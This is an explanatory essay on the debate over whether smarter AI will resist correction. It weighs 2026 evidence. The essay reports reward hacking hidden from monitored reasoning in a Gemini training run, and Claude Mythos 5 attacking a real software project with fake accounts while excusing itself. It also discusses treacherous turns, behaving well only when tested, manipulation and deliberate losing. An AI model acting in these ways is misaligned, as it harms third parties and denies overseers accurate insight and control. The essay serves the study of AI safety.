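Another reader thought Yudkowsky had misdiagnosed the disagreement. In this reader's view, most researchers would see the danger if told to assume that corrigibility training might break down in a smarter AI, but they didn't expect a method that had held up through careful testing to fail suddenly and invisibly at the next level of intelligence. This describes the dispute better than Yudkowsky did. The dispute centers on the claim behind Soares's laser analogy, that strong planning itself works against correction.

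### Can anyone test this theory?

A theory that treats good behaviour as possible concealment is hard to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, made this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's later book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They compared the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The suspicion could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

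Barnett and colleagues also pointed out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. OpenAI had made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and patching them. Barnett and colleagues expected this method to keep working as AIs became powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others.

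One forum reader replied that some of these behaviours might not appear until AIs were very capable, so the case for expecting them has to rest partly on logic. Bostrom had already predicted that AI would look safer as it got smarter, until the treacherous turn, so Yudkowsky's side didn't invent the point afterwards to explain away well-behaved chatbots. But if both sides predicted this good behaviour, it does little to settle the argument.

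In a separate online debate, one writer argued that chatbots' behaviour should still shift opinion somewhat, because they follow instructions and accept being shut down without any sign of a long-term strategy. His opponent answered that chatbots were barely agents yet. He added that a treacherous turn doesn't require pretence, since an AI might sincerely try to please its makers until it became clever enough to find a way to please them that they would hate.

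Evidence from existing AIs could undermine two claims in Yudkowsky's account. He expected that penalizing visible bad thoughts would leave the hidden ones in place, and that operators would carry on after a warning.

### Evidence from 2026

Operators can read the written reasoning of today's models, although it may not show everything the network is computing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental test of what happens when training penalises that text. In a small training run not part of any product, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

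Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

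This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's simpler route. The penalty made the reasoning look cleaner while the behaviour got worse, and this could have happened without the model knowing that anyone was reading its reasoning. But the model was taking shortcuts on tasks rather than planning against its operators, and this was one small run. Google also measured the effect and published it, whereas the operators Yudkowsky imagined would have celebrated the cleaner reasoning.

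Cheng also noted that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well a model can control its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Control over written reasoning is part of what step 5 would need, but the score isn't evidence that the model had any reason to use it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found more worrying behaviour by accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* from August, its staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an AI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) later described, Anthropic's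 Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the challenge in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly.

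None of this was a plan to take over, but it gives reason to doubt that people could catch a plot by reading an AI's reasoning. A bad excuse can make a harmful action look innocent even if the AI isn't trying to fool anyone, and Järviniemi and colleagues warned that such excuses could make monitoring harder. They advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its situation is simulated.

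XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The same doubt applies to a more encouraging report from December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), which covered findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Successful training would produce this result, but Yudkowsky expected to see the same result if training had removed only the visible part of the problem.

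Yudkowsky also expected operators to dismiss a warning, but the people running the July test did not. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and published an account of the incident on 4 August. By October, AISI had strengthened the security and monitoring of its tests and investigated why the model had behaved as it did. Anthropic also did its own analysis. This is only mild evidence against the forecast, because AISI tests models and does not build them, and investigating a warning is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than halting work on a model.

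## Whether an AI weak enough to be safe could prevent a disaster

Soares thought Yudkowsky had not been answering the question Ngo kept asking. Yudkowsky had explained why a superintelligence would be dangerous and said that odd, half-capable AIs might be around for a while first. Soares's notes of 18 September are about the "middle future", the time between those AIs and superintelligence. Yudkowsky seemed confident that a "scary" kind of AI, able to overpower the rest of the world, would arrive then in something like a single event, but Soares didn't think Yudkowsky had explained why.

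Soares split this confidence into two claims that he believed Ngo doubted. One is that AIs able to end the acute risk period, for good or ill, differ in kind from earlier AIs, which hardly matter. The other is that someone will build them "the day after tomorrow", in a world much like the present one, with a company such as DeepMind about to succeed. The alternative is a world where everyone is ten times richer and the major governments have made AGI projects central to public policy.

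### Is there a general core?

Yudkowsky often spoke of a general core of intelligence, a single capacity for reasoning that carries over to every domain. Soares set a rival hypothesis beside it: there is no such core, or engineers won't find it, or the important events will happen before they do. Speaking for Ngo, he counted GPT's success as evidence for the rival. Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

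odds after = odds before × (chance of GPT if a core matters ÷ chance of GPT if it doesn't)

If GPT was half as likely in a world where the core matters as in one where it doesn't, someone who started at even odds should now think there is a one in three chance that the core matters. Nobody in the log gave figures for this.

Yudkowsky has to show that the least intelligent AI that could make a difference, and not just a very clever one, would pursue goals consistently. This is because Ngo's case requires only that one AI be useful without being dangerous.

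Soares imagined Ngo comparing consequentialism with the conservation of momentum. That law has an exact form in the symmetries of physics, but people can apply it casually to tennis balls and trains, as long as they remember that a train also pushes against the Earth. A theory that general usually explains surprising things in surprising places. Soares imagined that Ngo hadn't seen consequentialism do this and suspected it was an elegant theory that wouldn't apply in practice.

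Soares guessed that Yudkowsky wasn't putting so much weight on the theory. It was enough for him that people already do something roughly like this:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × its attractiveness)

Soares thought the confidence came more from trying to picture how anyone might save the world. He wrote out how he expected the argument to go. Yudkowsky would say that every plan he could picture working needed an AI close to the scary kind. Ngo would answer that Yudkowsky was assuming today's politics, and that the future tends to turn out in unexpected ways. Yudkowsky would reply that people only suggested pleasant surprises, such as governments learning to coordinate, and never unpleasant ones like the United States banning home Covid tests.

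Both points are reasonable. An unpredictable future is no reason to expect good luck, but it makes it harder to be sure that no safe plan will work.

When they talked again on 4 October, Ngo offered nuclear weapons as an example of good luck. He said a Yudkowsky of the 1930s would have called an accurate forecast of the next 80 years insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky agreed that it had gone surprisingly well. But he said bombs don't produce more and more gold as their owners turn up a dial and then, at some unmarked setting, ignite the atmosphere.

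Better software would also weaken any control over chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that efficiency had improved 44-fold over seven years, which means the computing needed for the same result halved about every 15 months. Yudkowsky accepted that great powers controlling all the AI chips might keep a more bomb-like AGI locked up for that long. He thought they might have to control individual processors after the next big change in methods.

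### Can anything think without a goal?

A useful AI might be safe if it could think without pursuing a goal. Tallinn asked whether "not goal oriented cognition" was a contradiction in terms. Yudkowsky said it never quite became one, but sounded stranger the better one understood thinking. A pocket calculator does useful work without pursuing a goal. But tasks as big as the ones people do break into many smaller ones, and some of these require working backwards from a desired result. For example, an engineer may have to search for a bridge design that can carry 40 tonnes.

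Tallinn was also confused by Soares's claim that the consequentialism was in the plan and not in the thinking behind it. He took a plan to be a policy, a set of rules for acting, that a consequentialist produces. But human policies often require more thinking, as when a ship's standing orders require the captain to use her judgement in a storm. He couldn't see where to draw the line between a plan and the consequentialist that produced it.

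Yudkowsky didn't think the boundary mattered much, because a sophisticated enough policy is itself an engine. He suggested looking for consequentialism in the path events take, whatever the intent behind it. Tallinn replied that Soares's sentence still gave him a "compile error".

In a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gave a clearer example. A blender that blends apples well doesn't have the goal of blending apples. But if it spat out oranges, climbed off the counter, broke into the fridge for apples and blended those, and did this in several houses, he would say it had some consequentialism. It would be reaching the same result from different starting points. AlphaGo does this only on a Go board. A more dangerous version might lose on purpose so that people would play it more often and it would win more games in total.

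This test is more useful than the discussion of plans because it doesn't require knowing what a machine is thinking. It doesn't settle how far a machine must steer events before it can do anything valuable.

Tallinn attributed to Amodei the view that GPT-3 lacked only power, which would mean there was no separate core for engineers to discover. Yudkowsky had refused to argue about this in the log. On 4 October he told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei had more or less predicted it. But it didn't persuade him that enlarging GPT-3 about 1,700 times, to 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, could produce human-level ability.

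### A narrower mind, or one that can't model people

Another hope came out of Tallinn's interest in how little room the human genome has. Yudkowsky later estimated that room for Alexander:

3 billion letters × 2 bits each = 750 megabytes

He assumed that 90 percent of the human genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. Evolution couldn't store many ready-made skills in so little space, so each person has to be general enough to learn them. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 40,000 times as much. A network with that much room might become powerful while generalizing less across domains than a person does. Perhaps it could perform a pivotal act and still be narrow enough for people to make it corrigible.

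Tallinn doubted that the difference gave people much protection. He thought dropout, which engineers already used, exploited a similar principle. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

Yudkowsky objected that if an AI generalized badly, its corrigibility training on harmless tasks would also carry over less well to dangerous ones. It would also need enormous amounts of data. Go programs can get that much by playing millions of games against themselves, but nobody can easily simulate millions of attempts at nanotechnology.

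Yudkowsky also considered a superhuman engineer that was worse than a chimpanzee at predicting how others would react to it. Its makers would avoid training it on anything that rewards modelling other minds, including human writing, human Go games and social games between AIs. He thought this approach might delay the AI from hiding its plans but wouldn't reliably prevent it. He also thought that the approach on its own would produce an AI that plotted openly to kill its makers.

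One reader was more hopeful, because some people are brilliant at technical work and poor at manipulating others. Another replied that a general AI would teach itself to manipulate people, since manipulation helps with almost any goal. He said that switching off a "manipulate people" module wouldn't work if the AI could build a new one. Hiding from the AI that people exist would be difficult, and he didn't know what useful thing such an AI could do. A detector that interrupted manipulative thoughts seemed more promising to him, but he doubted anyone could build one that always worked.

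Developers have not kept human writing out of training: today's leading models learn from huge amounts of it.

### The forecasts of October 2021

On 4 October Ngo tried to derive predictions from the idea of a general core. If the core exists, he reasoned, even people of low ability have it. He expected narrow AI to surpass these people at research before anyone built an AGI, and thought it would then be strange for narrow AI to get stuck in the small gap between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected it would get stuck below the people of low ability. He thought a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence was far ahead of GPT-3, which could rearrange sentences about economics but would never have invented the hand axe.

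Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold its own against an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a GPT that had read the arguments online could do that without being able to do science. To invent nanotechnology, he said, it would have to throw away the generalizations behind its old answers, find new ways to represent a problem, and work out which questions to ask. He wondered why an AI that could do all this wouldn't notice that the world contained people.

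Ngo then predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", meaning by extensive pattern matching without deep reasoning, though he expected this to require new techniques. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, but perhaps not as shallow as Go. He pointed out that AI had already mastered Go but not mathematics.

He was more doubtful about science. He was fairly sure GPT-4 wouldn't write correct science papers. His prediction for a GPT-5 with GPT-3's design but more layers and training was still "largely 'nope'". If people found any way to get such papers from shallow systems within five years, he would suspect that the shallow skills had added up to deep ones. He thought an AI able to produce good hypotheses about nanotechnology would probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe.

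This makes his view hard to test. Correct papers would surprise him, but he could also take them as a sign that AI had become dangerous.

### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo returned to the question in January 2022, in reply to a forum post about asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. The post defended Yudkowsky's view that searching for such plans is dangerous even if the AI only gives advice. It argued that almost all possible plans fail, that most of the ones that work involve gaining power, and that most ways of gaining power are bad for people. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks:

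- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for poetry and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for the galaxy. That left the tasks in between, and he wanted to know what made curing cancer different from chess. He also found it suspicious that Einstein could do the tasks beyond Yudkowsky's line when most people couldn't.

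One reader suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe AI could probably solve it, while starting a large company is hard and also involves dealing with other people. Ngo agreed, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

Another reader thought a chess program was safe only because its makers had confined it to the board. An AI that knew about the outside world might advise its user to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realize that someone knew about his affair and lose on purpose.

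Ngo replied that a powerful, scheming AI would misbehave on almost any task, but that this is little evidence of how the first AI able to do a particular task would behave. Humans took over the world long before they could solve the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had shaped them for building civilizations. He hoped engineers could instead make AIs that were better at science than at taking over.

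Readers also disagreed about how much it matters that good plans are rare. One measured the rarity in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out a good plan:

bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of plans that are good)

If one plan in 100 is good, finding it takes about 7 bits of information. If one in 10 billion is good, it takes about 33 bits, which didn't seem like a fundamental obstacle to one reader. Another reader objected that a person might need ten hours to judge each plan, so checking 10 billion would take about 11 million years. The first reader answered that an AI can learn from comparisons between failures. Researchers had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. Although people can see when a backflip is improving, they may not notice that a plan to cure cancer is becoming a bid for power.

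### The Riemann hypothesis and other results of 2026

AI has now solved the third task on Ngo's list. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter of a certain function lie on a single line. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

AI had produced serious mathematics earlier in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Fable 5 was a language model that anyone had been able to use for several weeks. Scientific American reported that in September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after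 learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this.

In August a member of Anthropic's staff had asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that he saw no pathway from these approaches to the full hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was more struck by how the result came about, and said in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that Claude's work showed AI could do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people gave it.

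On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that four sets of checks, including one by a second, independently written checker, found no errors. People are still learning to read the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide leaves 13 steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language, although the Lean version proves them.

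Alpöge contributed the idea of combining two approaches in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. An existing argument for a related problem relied on something with no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of operations, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. This looks much like the new ways of representing a problem that Yudkowsky had listed as signs of deep thought.

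Ngo can claim to have forecast well. Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI has not taken over the world. Humans took over the world first and still hadn't proved the hypothesis when Claude did. Ngo had also expected AI to master mathematics before the more dangerous tasks.

But Yudkowsky had agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, and in September 2021 he had allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem that humans could not. The successful AIs were also general language models, from the same family as the Claude model that attacked a real software project in July's security test. Narrow mathematical systems would have best supported Ngo's hopes. No one can look inside Claude and tell whether it proved the theorem "shallowly".

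Yudkowsky's doubts about science papers have held up less well. Within the five years he considered, AI was producing correct research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He could fairly answer that when he doubted GPT-5, he had in mind a larger GPT-3, and that developers have since added training in reasoning. He could also answer that proving theorems is different from running experiments. But neither reply explains why AIs capable of this research have not yet caused the event he expected in the middle future.

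He himself was alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted him calling the problem the obvious canary in the coal mine, which people had named in advance for three decades. He expected the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not weapons-grade but suggests that the same process could go further.

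### Using AI labour without a perfect AI

None of these results ended the acute risk period. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a less dramatic use for AIs of intermediate ability, which is to help make the next generation of AIs safe. He argued for this in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shortly before he joined Anthropic.

Carlsmith accepted that AIs might have strange motives, and that a world run by an AI with slightly wrong goals could be worthless to people. He didn't think anyone needed to build an AI fit to run the world. An AI can follow instructions safely even if its motives are odd, just as an image classifier can be reliable even if it makes some mistakes no human would.

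He wanted such an AI to give more weight to its actions than to their results. A person with a firm rule against lying won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies tomorrow. In the same way, an AI should follow an instruction to shut down even though it can't follow any instructions afterwards.

This conflicts with Soares's laser analogy, in which effective plans look as though one consistent set of preferences governed them. Carlsmith answered that the theorems behind this idea don't rule out an agent's preferences changing over time. Even if inconsistency put an AI at a disadvantage, the disadvantage might be small. He noted that people who want more success in life often do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class than to make their preferences more consistent.

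He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares treated a takeover as involving almost no effort or risk for the AI, so that even a small desire for power would be enough to cause one. For an AI of intermediate ability, an attempt might fail. People can make failure more likely by limiting what the AI can do, and its reluctance to break rules or risk failure may then outweigh its desire for power.

Carlsmith conceded that companies will want some AIs to pursue goals over years, and that an AI forbidden to lie could look for a way to gain power without lying. He also granted that it might fake good behaviour in tests, and that strange motives would make it harder to predict in new situations. He called it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down power, and he wanted people to leave that situation quickly if they ever had to enter it.

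His plan requires AIs to become good at alignment research before they can take over. In the 2022 discussion, Ngo called it an open question whether solving alignment was harder than killing everyone. One reader thought killing everyone should be easy, because people can survive only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Carlsmith takes some hope from the results in mathematics, which show AIs doing original research when asked. But although a computer could check the Riemann proof line by line, nobody has a program that can check whether an AI's proposal for aligning its successor will work.
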